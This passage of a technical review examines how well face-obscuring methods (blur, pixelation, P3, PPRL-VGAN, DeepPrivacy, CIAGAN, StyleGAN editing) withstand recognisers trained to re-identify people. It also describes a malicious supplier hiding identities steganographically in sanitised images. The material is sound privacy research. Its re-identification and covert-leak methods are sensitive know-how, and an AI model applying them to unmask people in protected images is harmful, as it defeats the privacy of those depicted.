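| Pixelation, 16-pixel blocks | 57.56 | 72.23 | 96.25 | 98.75 |
| P3, threshold 20 | 40.02 | 58.38 | 97.50 | 100 |
| P3, threshold 10 | 31.21 | 51.28 | 93.75 | 100 |
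| P3, threshold 1 | 17.42 | 34.79 | 83.75 | 95.00 |
| YouTube blur | – | – | 57.75 | 85.75 |
| Random guessing | 0.19 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 12.50 |

In the more informative celebrity results, even the coarsest pixelation lowered the network's accuracy by only 18 percentage points. The faces measured 224 by 224 pixels, so blocks of 16 by 16 pixels left a grid of 14 by 14 grey values. That grid can hold more than 1,500 bits at eight bits per value, and identifying one of 530 people takes just over nine. P3 at its strictest setting hid much more, but the network still did about 92 times better than guessing.

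The 40-person results are less dramatic than they look because the test set held only 80 photographs. The apparent improvement from 95% on clear faces to 96.25% on coarsely pixelated ones is a difference of one photograph. The celebrity test may have been somewhat easy because the researchers divided press photographs between training and testing at random, so pictures from the same event could have ended up in both sets.

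The networks identified people without reconstructing their faces. As Richard McPherson explained in Inverse's *Neural networks can see past pixelated blurred images*, "they don't know what it originally looked like". They could identify only people they had been trained to recognise. That limitation matters little to the kind of attacker McPherson and colleagues had in mind, such as a storage company that wants to know which of a social network's users appear in an obscured photograph.

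### Did human viewers score 0.19%?

Several news reports presented these results as a comparison between people and machines. IBTimes UK wrote that humans identified 0.19% of faces in one dataset and 2.5% in another, while the network identified 71.53% and 96.25%. Quartz's *None of your pixelated or blurred information will stay safe* also gave 0.19% as the human figure.

No human viewers took part in the experiment. The figures are the chance rates, 1/530 and 1/40, which McPherson and colleagues label as random guessing. Their only evidence about human performance is their remark that they could not identify the faces blurred by YouTube.

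The comparison is especially misleading for the 71.53% score, which the network achieved on 2-pixel blocks. Blocks of that size leave a grid of 112 by 112 values, enough for anyone who knows the celebrities to recognise many of them. McPherson and colleagues thought people could probably recognise even the smaller AT&T faces through 8-pixel blocks. They also cite an earlier experiment in which participants recognised some famous people despite blur or pixelation, and did better with moving clips than with stills. The 2016 results show that a machine can identify a face that strangers would not recognise, but they do not measure how far the machine outperforms people.

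### What more relevant training data adds

Hao and colleagues tested how the choice of training data affects recognition by training the same networks on three sets, one for each attacker they considered: clear faces only (T1), clear faces plus faces obscured by other protections (T2), and clear faces plus faces obscured by the exact protection under test (T3). In the Gaussian blur test, for example, the obscured faces in T2 were made with pixelation and with median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

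This experiment again used FaceScrub's 530 celebrities, with images of 128 by 128 pixels and two larger networks, VGG19 and ResNet50. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent, with VGG19 before the slash and ResNet50 after it. Random guessing would score about 0.2%.

| Protection | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 15-pixel window | 10.6 / 21.9 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 86.3 / 84.7 |
| Gaussian blur, 35-pixel window | 0.7 / 0.9 | 15.2 / 43.0 | 81.1 / 79.8 |
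| Pixelation, 5-pixel blocks | 5.5 / 20.8 | 40.8 / 60.6 | 87.7 / 88.4 |
| Pixelation, 15-pixel blocks | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 65.1 / 64.3 |
| Pixelation, 35-pixel blocks | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 37.3 / 32.3 |
| P3, threshold 10 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 67.8 / 57.9 |
| Scrambling | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 78.4 / 75.0 |

A naive test would have passed the 35-pixel blur as almost perfectly private, yet the T3 attacker named about four people in five. Training on the wrong protection helped only when it resembled the right one. Median blur taught the networks a good deal about Gaussian blur, but neither blur prepared them for coarse pixelation. (For 35-pixel blocks, the study's text puts the T3 accuracy above 50%, but its own results table has the lower figures given here.)

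The scrambling result is the most surprising, because scrambling randomly flips the signs of the JPEG coefficients. But flipping a sign doesn't change the coefficient's size, and the sizes differ from face to face. Of the methods Hao and colleagues tested, only the k-Same family, which hides each person in a group, kept the T3 attacker below 10%.

Blur and pixelation are not equally strong at the same setting, so the results do not show that pixelation is inherently safer. A Gaussian blur gives most weight to pixels near the centre of its window. By the formula Hao and colleagues used, the 35-pixel window has a standard deviation of only about five pixels, whereas pixelation with a 35-pixel block gives every pixel in the block the same value.

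They also report that training on clear and obscured faces together worked better than training on obscured faces alone, but they give no separate score for obscured-only training. Adding obscured pictures to the training set raised VGG19's accuracy on clear faces from 83.8% to 88.6%, while ResNet50's fell from 89.0% to 88.4%.

In a verification test, the networks compared obscured faces with clear ones. The score was the probability that a network rated a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 35-pixel blur, VGG19's score rose from 0.561 under T1 to 0.963 under T3. For 35-pixel blocks, the T3 score was 0.591 with VGG19 but 0.780 with ResNet50, so testing only VGG19 would have made pixelation look much safer. Hao and colleagues split each person's photographs between training and testing, so the networks had already trained on everyone in the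 test, although they present the test as relevant to people outside any known list.

### What later tests changed

Hanisch and colleagues repeated the attack on 1,000 celebrities with newer recognisers and found that protecting the gallery is no longer enough. Every recogniser was given protected examples of the people to be identified, but those that had learned their embeddings from clear faces identified fewer than 30% of the blurred faces. A version of ArcFace first trained on blurred pictures of 9,000 other people identified more than 60%. The attacker therefore gains most by retraining the part of the network that computes the embedding, because a network trained on clear faces may discard information that survives blurring.

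The old Eigenfaces method was the worst of the recognisers tested on clear faces, yet it beat most of the others on blurred faces and on a noisy form of pixelation. Broad patterns of light and dark remain after both kinds of protection, which helps explain why pixelation had so little effect in the early experiments. The best recogniser for clear photographs may therefore be a poor choice for testing a privacy tool.

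Hanisch and colleagues also provide better evidence on training sets that mix protected and clear pictures. Training with only a quarter of the pictures protected often worked as well as training with all of them protected. For a method that randomly removes pixels, protecting 75% of the pictures worked better than protecting all of them. Hanisch and colleagues suggest that the clear pictures help the network learn which features matter, while the protected ones train it to cope with the noise.

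Blur and pixelation remain standard options despite these results. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software collection for face de-identification, includes both and pixelates in 16-pixel blocks by default. With that block size, McPherson and colleagues' network identified 57.56% of the celebrities from faces 224 pixels wide. The same setting would reduce a face 64 pixels wide to a four-by-four grid of blocks.

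## How much identity survives when a VAE-GAN redraws the face?

PPRL-VGAN, Chen and colleagues' system, combines a VAE with a GAN to redraw a person's expression on somebody else's face. A recogniser trained on its output has much less identity information to use than one trained on pixelated photos of celebrities, and it does only somewhat better than guessing. It is hard to say how much protection this proves, because a weak recogniser could also explain the low accuracy.

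### Drawing one person's smile on another person's face

For each photograph, the program samples a latent code of 128 numbers from the distribution the encoder produces. It then attaches an identity code, a list with one position for each person in the training set. The list has a 1 in the position of the person whose face the output should show and 0s everywhere else. With eight people, the decoder turns the combined 136 numbers into a new picture. Moving the 1 to another position produces a different person's face with the same expression.

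The training uses three discriminators: D¹ for realism, D² for identity and D³ for expression. (They share most of their layers, so they amount to one network with three outputs.) D¹ trains on real and redrawn pictures, but D² and D³ train only on real ones. The encoder and decoder adjust their weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[0.108\log\big(1-D^1(\hat I)\big)+0.6\log\big(1-D^2_{c}(\hat I)\big)+0.29\log\big(1-D^3_{e}(\hat I)\big)\Big]+0.002\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|I)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

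Here *I* is the clear photograph, *Î* the redrawn picture and *z* the latent code. *D²<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that the redrawn picture shows the substitute, and *D³<sub>e</sub>* is the probability that it has the original expression. Each logarithmic term falls as its probability rises. The last term is the usual VAE term that limits how much information the code can hold.

Suppose the system redraws a smiling Ana as Ben, with the made-up values in the table.

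| Term | What lowers it | Weight | Example value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D¹ | The picture looks real | 0.108 | Probability 0.5 | −0.07 |
| D² | The face looks like Ben's | 0.6 | Probability 0.9 | −1.38 |
| D³ | The face smiles | 0.29 | Probability 0.8 | −0.47 |
| KL | The cloud of codes is close to the standard one | 0.002 | Divergence 20 | +0.04 |

None of the terms refers to Ana. *Generative Adversarial Networks*, a survey of privacy and security uses (Cai, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), describes D² as meant to make an identifier get the redrawn face wrong, but the formula specifically rewards a resemblance to Ben. This still removes some traces of Ana. If D² gives Ben a probability of 0.9 and Ana 0.05, removing whatever suggests Ana could raise Ben's probability to 0.95, lowering the total by another 0.42.

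If D² cannot detect a trace of Ana, only the KL term discourages the encoder from keeping it, and only very weakly. Identifying one of eight people takes three bits, or about 2.1 in the formula's units, so storing a name in the code could add as little as 0.004 to the total. Storing it may even help, because people smile in different ways and some information about who is smiling could help the decoder draw a convincing smile.

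Chen and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations. They report that training is very sensitive to the weights, so a different choice might leave more or less identity in the redrawn face.

### Three attacks on six cartoon characters and eight people

The tests used two datasets. FERG has 55,769 images of six cartoon characters, each showing one of seven expressions. MUG has videos of real people performing the same expressions. From MUG, Chen and colleagues kept the eight people with the most images and dropped the first and last 20 frames of each clip, where faces are mostly neutral. This left 11,549 frames. For each identity and expression, they trained the system on a random 85% of the images and tested it on the rest. They redrew every image once with each identity code, producing six versions of each FERG image and eight of each MUG image.

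The attacker working with pictures uses a new network of the same design as D². The table gives accuracy in per cent. The expression columns give a separate classifier's accuracy in recognising the expression from the same material.

| What the attacker works with | Identity, FERG | Identity, MUG | Expression, FERG | Expression, MUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures throughout (no protection) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.90 |
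| Scenario I: clear training pictures, redrawn test pictures | 17.01 | 12.80 | 93.02 | 82.33 |
| Scenario II: redrawn pictures with the original names | 28.30 | 22.08 | 95.00 | 85.14 |
| Scenario III: latent codes with the original names | 22.42 | 20.62 | 100 | 87.58 |
| Random guessing | 16.67 | 12.50 | 14.29 | 14.29 |

The scenario I scores are close to chance, probably because the recogniser usually named the substitute rather than guessing. Each MUG test photograph appears redrawn as all eight people, including the person it really shows, so a recogniser that always named the substitute would be right on exactly one version in eight, or 12.50%. The measured score was close to that, at 12.80%. The recogniser also had the same design as D² and trained on the same clear photographs, so PPRL-VGAN had in effect been trained to defeat this attacker.

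Scenario II, the parrot attack, beat chance by about 12 percentage points on FERG and 10 on MUG. Chen and colleagues accept that some identity leaks into the pictures. The FERG advantage may be smaller than it looks, because some characters have more pictures than others. For this reason, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, put the guessing rate on FERG at 19.83%, presumably the score an attacker would get by always naming the character with the most pictures. The attack on latent codes beat that rate by less than three percentage points.

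Six characters and eight people make a very small sample, and all of them were in the system's training set. Chen and colleagues left tests on other people to later work, so the scores don't show how well the system would hide the identity of someone it wasn't trained on.

The random split of the MUG video frames adds another uncertainty. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so most test frames have a close copy among the training frames. This can help an attacker, who may recognise the lighting or head position from the same clip. It can also help the protection, because the system has already trained on near-copies of the frames it must hide. A test on clips from another day would avoid both effects.

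### The code holds at least as much identity as the picture

On both datasets, identification was less accurate from latent codes than from redrawn pictures, while expression recognition was more accurate from the codes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the code is largely free of identity information. But the decoder draws the picture from the code, so any identity information in the picture must also be in the code.

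The formal version of this argument uses mutual information, written *I(Y;Z)*, which is the number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. According to the data processing inequality, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Let *Y* be the person in the photograph, *Z* the latent code, *C* the identity code and *Î* the redrawn picture. The decoder computes *Î* from *Z* and *C*, so

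$$I(Y;\hat I)\;\le\; I(Y;Z,C)\;=\;I(Y;Z)+I(Y;C\mid Z)\;=\;I(Y;Z)$$

The term *I(Y;C|Z)* is zero because the program chooses the substitute without regard to who is in the photograph.

An attacker who has the codes and the decoder could pick a substitute at random, draw the picture and give it to the scenario II classifier. This would score about 28.30% on FERG, so the codes must allow more than 22.42%. The attacker could also draw all six versions from the same code and combine the classifier's answers.

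The argument depends on choosing the substitute independently of who the visitor is. Suppose an operator had the program never redraw Ana as Ana, but choose from the other seven people each time. Each picture would then rule out the person whose face it showed. After enough redrawn pictures of the same visitor, the only face that had never appeared would be the visitor's own.

The lower scores from latent codes must therefore come from the attack. One likely cause is the smaller training set, which on FERG had about 47,000 codes, compared with about 284,000 redrawn pictures. Another is the classifier, because the image network does not suit a list of 128 numbers. Chen and colleagues tried three alternatives and reported the best, a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. On MUG, the 1.5-point gap could also be due to chance, because the test set had only about 1,700 codes. The six-point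 gap on FERG is too large to be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues offer a way to describe such results. They measure the information that a particular family of models, *V*, can use:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

*H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X)* is the lowest average penalty any model in the family can achieve when predicting *Y* from *X*, and *H<sub>V</sub>(Y)* is the lowest achievable without *X*. The penalty is large when a model gives the right answer a low probability.

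Processing can increase usable information, but not mutual information. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a program that reads English can't use it until someone decrypts it. PPRL-VGAN's decoder may similarly turn traces of identity in the code into visual patterns that an image network can learn more easily.

### What a measured score proves

Apart from sampling error, a classifier's accuracy is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. It also gives a lower bound on the information in the picture. Rearranging a formula from Feutry and colleagues gives, for *N* equally common people and an accuracy of *a*,

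$$I(Y;\hat I)\;\ge\;\log_2 N-(1-a)\log_2(N-1)-H(a)$$

where *H(a)* = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1−*a*) log₂ (1−*a*). With eight people and an accuracy of 22.08%, the result is 3 − 2.19 − 0.76, or about 0.05 bits. The scenario II score thus proves that a redrawn picture carries at least 0.05 of the three bits needed to name somebody. It does not rule out that the picture carries all three.

An upper limit on every attacker's accuracy would require an upper limit on the identity information that survives. Feutry and colleagues estimate such a limit for their own encoder, but they assume that the classifier they trained is good enough, which is uncertain.

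Their results on FERG also give a reason to try stronger attacks on PPRL-VGAN. They trained a second network to identify the character from the code, while training the encoder to push that network towards guessing. The network's accuracy fell from 99.97% to 63.63%, while expression recognition fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. When they trained the encoder to suppress identity more strongly, both fell to the level of guessing. Their encoder opposed identification more directly than PPRL-VGAN does, yet 63.63% is far above the 22.42% that Chen and colleagues report. PPRL-VGAN may hide identity better, or the attack on it may have been weaker. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because the two studies used different encoders and different attacking networks.

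Training against an adversary can also give a misleading result if the test uses the same kind of adversary. Xu and colleagues examined representations that were supposed to hide a sensitive attribute, on three datasets common in fairness research. The representations hid the attribute well from the type of network used in training but leaked it to other types. The PPRL-VGAN test used only one type of attacking image network, which had the same design as D².

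Recent work still relies on this kind of score. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) trains an encoder to make each person especially hard to distinguish from the most similar people. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they report that an adversary was right less than 1% of the time, with a chance rate below 0.1%. Because these figures are rounded, the adversary could still have been ten times better than chance. Klein and Nabi also took competing systems' scores from earlier papers, so those systems may have faced different adversaries.

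### How a small advantage grows over many pictures

Most of these tests score one image at a time. *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation* (2024), for example, measures leakage from protected video by having a pre-trained network identify the person in one random frame, but an attacker who has the video can use all the frames.

Suppose an attacker has 150 redrawn pictures of the same unknown person, who is one of the eight people in MUG. The attacker's classifier names somebody for each picture, and the attacker picks the most frequent name. Suppose also that:

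- the classifier names the right person 22.08% of the time;
- the other seven people share the remaining guesses equally, at 11.13% each;
- an error on one picture has no bearing on the next.

On average, the right person gets about 33 votes and each of the seven others gets about 17. Each of the others has about a 1% chance of tying or beating the right person. The chance that at least one of them does is about 6%, so the right person wins the vote roughly 94% of the time.

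A slightly better classifier would need fewer pictures. Liu, Tan and Garg retrained PPRL-VGAN for *Subverting Privacy-Preserving GANs*, using the same basic design and a slightly different selection of frames, and the scenario II attack scored 29% on MUG instead of 22.08%. Under the same assumptions, a classifier with 29% accuracy would need about 60 pictures to reach 94%.

Real errors are not independent, however. At 25 frames a second, 150 frames last six seconds, and the face hardly changes from one frame to the next. If the classifier mistakes Ana for Carla in one frame, it will probably do so again in the next. PPRL-VGAN draws a new random code for each picture, and voting can average out errors caused by that randomness. But if Ana's redrawn faces consistently resemble Carla's, voting cannot correct the error, and more pictures only make the attacker more confident of the wrong name.

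The average score may also hide large differences between people. If the eight people had equally many pictures, a classifier that always recognised one of them and was right about the others about 11% of the time would also score 22.08% overall. Voting would identify that one person every time and probably fail for most of the others. Predicting the effect of pooling would require knowing how often the classifier confuses each person with each of the others on pictures from separate recordings.

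The attacker must also know that the pictures show the same person. This is easy when they come from one continuous shot, and harder when they come from different days.

### A version that hides the name in the picture

Liu, Tan and Garg modified PPRL-VGAN, a face sanitiser, and imagined a supplier who publishes the modified version. A user downloads it, runs the attacks from scenarios I and II as privacy checks, and finds the scores acceptable. The user then publishes redrawn pictures, and the supplier tries to recover the original identities from them. Because the user can inspect the whole network, the modified version must take the same inputs as the original and use only ordinary layers.

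The modified system identifies the person while the encoder still has access to the clear face. It redraws the face as usual, then hides the identity in the finished picture through changes too faint to see, a technique called steganography. The position and order of the changes depend on the expression and the substitute face. The supplier can recognise both in the published picture and, knowing the rule, work out where the identity is hidden.

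| Test | FERG, honest | FERG, modified | MUG, honest | MUG, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario I check | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Scenario II check | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Names recovered by the supplier | – | 1.00 | – | 0.97 |

A user comparing the check results for the two versions would see almost no difference. Expression classifiers scored 100% with both, so the hidden signal also had little effect on usefulness.

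The scenario II classifier failed even though it was trained on labelled pictures that contained the hidden names. The same name takes a different form when the expression or the substitute changes, so the classifier would have to learn both to detect the faint signal and to decode it. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the picture contains the full identity, but the tester's network cannot use it.

A tester might detect the hidden name more easily by first sorting the pictures by expression and substitute. MUG has only 56 such combinations, and the hidden name should have the same arrangement within each one. Liu, Tan and Garg did not test this approach.

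They also hid enough information to rebuild pictures that closely resembled the original photographs. On MUG, an 18-bit secret was enough, and the scenario II check still scored 0.300. But 18 bits can distinguish only 262,144 pictures, so the reconstruction must have relied heavily on what the network had learned about those eight people. A stranger's face would need much more hidden data. Hiding more data also made the leak easier to detect. With a 48-bit secret, the scenario II score rose to 0.384.

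### Untrusted suppliers and honest tools

The experiment shows that a tool from an unknown supplier can pass these two checks and still fail to protect privacy. The danger comes mainly from the supplier and anyone who learns the hiding rule. An attacker who doesn't know the rule would do about as badly as the user's own test.

Releasing only an estimate of the expression, instead of the picture, would not necessarily remove this danger. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) shows that a supplier can also hide information in an estimate. In one test, a smile detector gave a single number between 0 and 1, from which its maker could infer whether the person was white.

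A simple version of the trick would give 0 or 0.2 to people who are not smiling and 0.8 or 1 to people who are. The user sees a correct answer about the smile, while the choice within each pair reveals the hidden attribute. Malekzadeh and colleagues tested attributes such as race, not names, but a score with enough decimal places could also encode a name. They found that the outputs of classifiers not trained to do this revealed little about the hidden attribute.

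Inspecting a supplied network may not solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, for some learning methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor (a hidden way to control what a model does) that even someone with the network's weights and training data cannot detect. The result concerns classifiers, so it does not prove that the same is possible in a face-privacy system.

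Liu, Tan and Garg had to add parts to PPRL-VGAN and train them specifically to extract and hide identity. Their success shows that a scenario II score of 0.30 is compatible with anything from a slight identity leak to a complete one, so the score cannot establish whether it came from an original or a modified system. It does not show that the original PPRL-VGAN also hides complete identities in its pictures.

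A system can also hide information without anyone designing it to. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a network that turns aerial photographs into street maps and back again. In one example, black dots on a white roof disappeared from the map, where the area looked solid grey, but reappeared in the rebuilt photograph. The network had stored the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. It was trained to reconstruct the original photograph accurately, and hiding the details helped it do that.

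PPRL-VGAN's training has no such reward, so the same kind of accidental hiding is less likely. The reward for a convincing expression could still favour keeping some traces of the person.

Compression might remove some hidden signals. Chu and colleagues found that saving the map as an ordinary JPEG ruined the reconstruction. But a malicious supplier could design the signal to survive JPEG compression, so it is not a reliable defence against one. A more direct precaution is to erase the original face before the generator receives the picture, as systems that insert a completely new face do.

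## Do faces replaced by a GAN resist a recogniser trained on them?

Faces replaced by a GAN only partly resist a recogniser trained on them. DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN erase the original face and generate a new one with a GAN, but recognisers trained on their output have identified the right person out of 200 about 30% of the time, against 0.5% for guessing. Other systems edit a real face with StyleGAN, a generator of high-resolution portraits. The edited faces range from almost unrecognisable to almost unprotected, depending on how much of the real face the operator keeps.

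### What each design lets through

DeepPrivacy covers the face with a box and fills the box with a generated face that matches the surroundings. Its generator receives the picture around the box and seven keypoints, which mark the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders, according to *Safe Fakes*, a study by Klomp, van Rijn and colleagues of how well such faces can train face detectors. A program can find these keypoints even on a face 10 pixels wide.

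CIAGAN uses 27 landmarks and blacks out only the face itself, so more of the hair and outline remains. Its generator also receives an identity code, which selects one of 1,200 celebrities from the training set. *CIAGAN* (2020), the paper that introduced the system, reports a test of whether this is merely face swapping. Two recognisers did no better than guessing when identifying the chosen celebrity from the new face, so the new face is apparently not a copy of the celebrity's.

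StyleGAN methods start from the whole face. Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh (2022), in *Examining StyleGAN as a Utility-Preserving Face De-identification Method*, work in three steps:

1. An encoder estimates a latent code for the real photograph, and an optimiser adjusts the code until the face drawn from it closely resembles the original.
2. The program combines this code with that of an invented "auxiliary" face. StyleGAN draws a picture in 18 style layers, from coarse features such as pose and head shape to fine ones such as skin texture. The first few layers come from the real face and the rest from the auxiliary one.
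3. StyleGAN decodes the mixture into a new portrait.

The operator sets the mixing level. At level 0-3, layers 0 to 3 come from the real person, and at level 0-8, layers 0 to 8 do.

FALCO, another StyleGAN method, changes the code by optimisation instead of mixing. *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization* (2023) describes optimising the new code to keep the attributes of the real face and to limit the similarity between the two identities to a set margin.

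The data processing inequality limits what DeepPrivacy's new faces can reveal, as it does for PPRL-VGAN's pictures. The generator cannot put more information about Ana into the new face than it receives from the surroundings and the seven keypoints. The surroundings stay visible in the published picture anyway, so the new face can add only what the keypoints reveal. An edited face has no such limit, because the encoder computes its code specifically to reproduce the original. This suggests the hypothesis that editing a face leaks more identity than filling a gap.

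### DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN against trained recognisers

Hanisch and colleagues ran their test on both of these systems, as well as on blur, using photographs of 1,000 celebrities from CelebA, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Each person had 8 to 20 photographs, cropped to the face. In the parrot tests, three quarters of the protected pictures formed the gallery.

Recognisers that learned their embeddings from clear faces scored below 30% against both DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, even with a protected gallery. ArcFace retrained on protected faces scored between 30% and 60% against DeepPrivacy, better than naive recognition. Against CIAGAN it scored below 30%, and naive recognition did best. Naive recognition had no clear lead against any of the other nine protections in the study.

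Hanisch and colleagues suggest that faces replaced by CIAGAN make poor training data. CIAGAN replaces each face with another that shares traits such as sex and age. If it draws a new substitute for each picture, twelve training pictures labelled "Ana" show twelve different faces. The network has to give all twelve similar embeddings, and Ben's pictures may show some of the same substitutes, so it learns little about which facial features to measure. A network trained on clear faces, by contrast, has already learned features that can detect whatever traits survive the replacement.

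This explanation implies that the low parrot score reflects a poor attack as well as good protection. CIAGAN leaves more of the surroundings in place than DeepPrivacy and passes more landmarks to its generator. An attacker could remove the misleading data by blacking out the substituted face, then train a recogniser on the rest of the picture. That attack might work at least as well on CIAGAN as retraining did on DeepPrivacy.

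Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh found almost no difference between CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy: a recogniser trained on protected faces identified the right person in 31.2% of CIAGAN pictures and 30.1% of DeepPrivacy pictures. They protected 5,007 CelebA photographs of 200 people and used 70% of the results for training. FaceNet turned each picture into an embedding, which was then classified by support vector machines, classifiers that learn a boundary between two groups. Each machine compared one pair of people, and the person with the most votes across all pairs was taken as the match.

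Only the support vector machines learned from protected faces. FaceNet kept the features it had learned from clear ones, so retraining it might raise both scores. CIAGAN failed to process 831 of the photographs, or 17%, because its face detection step found no usable face, so its score covers a somewhat different set of pictures.

The same study asked human viewers to pick the original person from a line-up. They identified people from CIAGAN's pictures significantly more often than from DeepPrivacy's. The hair and outline that CIAGAN keeps may have helped them.

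Replacing a face does not always protect a person better than blurring it. In *SEBA*, which presents a software framework for testing anonymisation, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) trained recognisers on protected pictures of 100 people chosen because they were easy to tell apart. The heaviest blurs and eye masks reduced accuracy to below 40%, and in some cases below 30%, but the recognisers were more accurate on faces replaced by DeepPrivacy. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. An earlier study by Todt and colleagues found that parrot recognition, which trains the recogniser on protected faces, worked better on both DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN than trying to restore the original faces first.

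Most of the leak probably comes from hair, neck, clothing and background, because DeepPrivacy's seven keypoints, two of them on the shoulders, reveal little about who someone is. As in the FaceScrub tests, two pictures of a celebrity from the same event could share all of these features. The results therefore don't show that a recogniser can detect the original face in the new one. Training the same recogniser on pictures with the face blacked out would be a simple control. If it scored just as well, the new face would be adding nothing to the leak, and the remedy would be to cover more of the picture.

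### Does editing leak more than filling a gap?

The StyleGAN study is the best test because its attacker used the same recogniser on the same people for all three designs. For the StyleGAN pictures in the table, the attacker knew the mixing level but did not have the exact photographs used or the auxiliary faces. The last two columns show how often Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, gave the same gender and emotion before and after protection.

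| Protection | Layers from the real face | Right name (%) | Same gender (%) | Same emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN 0-0 | 1 of 18 | 1.9 | 47 | 51 |
| StyleGAN 0-2 | 3 of 18 | 6.0 | 60 | 62 |
| StyleGAN 0-3 | 4 of 18 | 18.6 | 88 | 73 |
| StyleGAN 0-4 | 5 of 18 | 34.2 | 94 | 77 |
| StyleGAN 0-5 | 6 of 18 | 63.4 | 96 | 80 |
| StyleGAN 0-6 | 7 of 18 | 88.6 | 96 | 82 |
| StyleGAN 0-8 | 9 of 18 | 99.3 | 98 | 84 |
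| CIAGAN | – | 31.2 | 81 | 52 |
| DeepPrivacy | – | 30.1 | 89 | 60 |

The hypothesis does not hold in general. At level 0-3, the edited faces were harder to identify than those from either gap-filling system and kept the emotion more often. At level 0-4 they were slightly easier to identify, and from level 0-5 they were much easier. Identification depends on how much of the real face reaches the output. Editing can let far more of it through, but the operator can limit this by choosing a low level. StyleGAN also redraws the background, which removes clues that DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN leave in place.

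Moving from level 0-3 to 0-5 more than triples the attacker's accuracy but raises the emotion match by only seven percentage points. Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh chose this method because they expected coarse layers to carry useful attributes and fine ones to carry identity. In their results, however, layers 4 to 6 carry a great deal of identity, well before the finest layers.

The study's own conclusion is more favourable to StyleGAN. It compares the results for CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy with those of a StyleGAN attacker who did not know the mixing level, and who scored 14.8% for level 0-3 and 20.0% for level 0-4. But the attackers of CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy trained on pictures from the system they were attacking, while the attacker without the level, by the study's description, trained on one level and was scored on pictures from others. This explains why that attacker scored 11.1% in the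 row for level 0-0, even though an attacker who knew the level scored only 1.9%. The figures in the table are the fairer comparison.

Even those figures may be too low. When the attacker had the exact photographs as well as the mixing level, accuracy at level 0-3 fell from 18.6% to 11.7%. The attacker could have ignored the photographs and kept the higher accuracy, so the better-informed attack was not the best possible one.

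Results from ready-made recognisers are also mixed. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) measured the average cosine similarity between FaceNet embeddings of each face before and after protection. FALCO scored 0.48, compared with 0.19 for DeepPrivacy and 0.18 for CIAGAN, which fits the hypothesis. FALCO's margin deliberately permits some similarity, which may partly explain its higher score. But RiDDLE, which also works on a StyleGAN code, had the lowest score, at 0.03.

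RiDDLE's result also shows why a naive score can mislead. The system encrypts the latent code with a password, and someone with the password can recover the face. The protected picture must therefore still hold a great deal of information about the person, even though FaceNet measures almost no resemblance. A similarity score doesn't show whether an attacker without the password can learn to use that information.

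In a research poster, *Haha! Caught you*, Gupta and Torra ran a different kind of test on StyleID, another system that separates identity from other features in StyleGAN's code. They tried to link its protected images to the originals. Their program describes each image as a list of numbers, called a record, and links each original record to the nearest protected one. The link is correct if both records come from the same image. In some settings, the program linked more than 50% of the records correctly. The StyleID variant that swaps regions of the face using a segmentation mask was the hardest to link.

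One of the three distance measures weights each number to produce as many correct links as possible, which requires knowing the right answers. The test also matches each protected image with the photograph it came from, which is easier than matching a different photograph of the same person. The 50% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what a stranger could do. Gupta and Torra add that the risk depends on the size of the database, since a larger one contains more possible wrong matches.

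### When one person always gets the same new face

CIAGAN's identity code lets the operator decide how often a person's substitute changes. A permanent substitute is convenient for video, where a face that changed in every frame would flicker and make the person hard to follow across a room. It also gives the person a pseudonym. Hanisch and colleagues distinguish anonymisation, which should break the connection between a person and the data, from pseudonymisation, which keeps a connection to another identifier, in this case the new face.

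Suppose the office with the lobby camera gives each of its 60 staff a permanent substitute, drawn at random from CIAGAN's 1,200 identities. Ana has a 95% chance of being the only person in the office with hers. An attacker can run an ordinary recogniser on the published video and group similar faces together, without a gallery or any training on protected images. One group might show a woman who arrives at 8.50 every day except Thursday. The attacker doesn't know her name, but would learn it by spending one morning in the lobby, and could then identify her in every earlier picture in the group.

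If the system drew a new substitute face for each visit, an attacker could use the same morning to identify Ana in only one visit's pictures, unless her hair, clothes or routine linked them to pictures from other visits. New substitutes also create the confusing training data that seems to have hampered ArcFace in the tests by Hanisch and colleagues. With a permanent substitute, all of Ana's training pictures would show much the same face, which should make the parrot attack easier.

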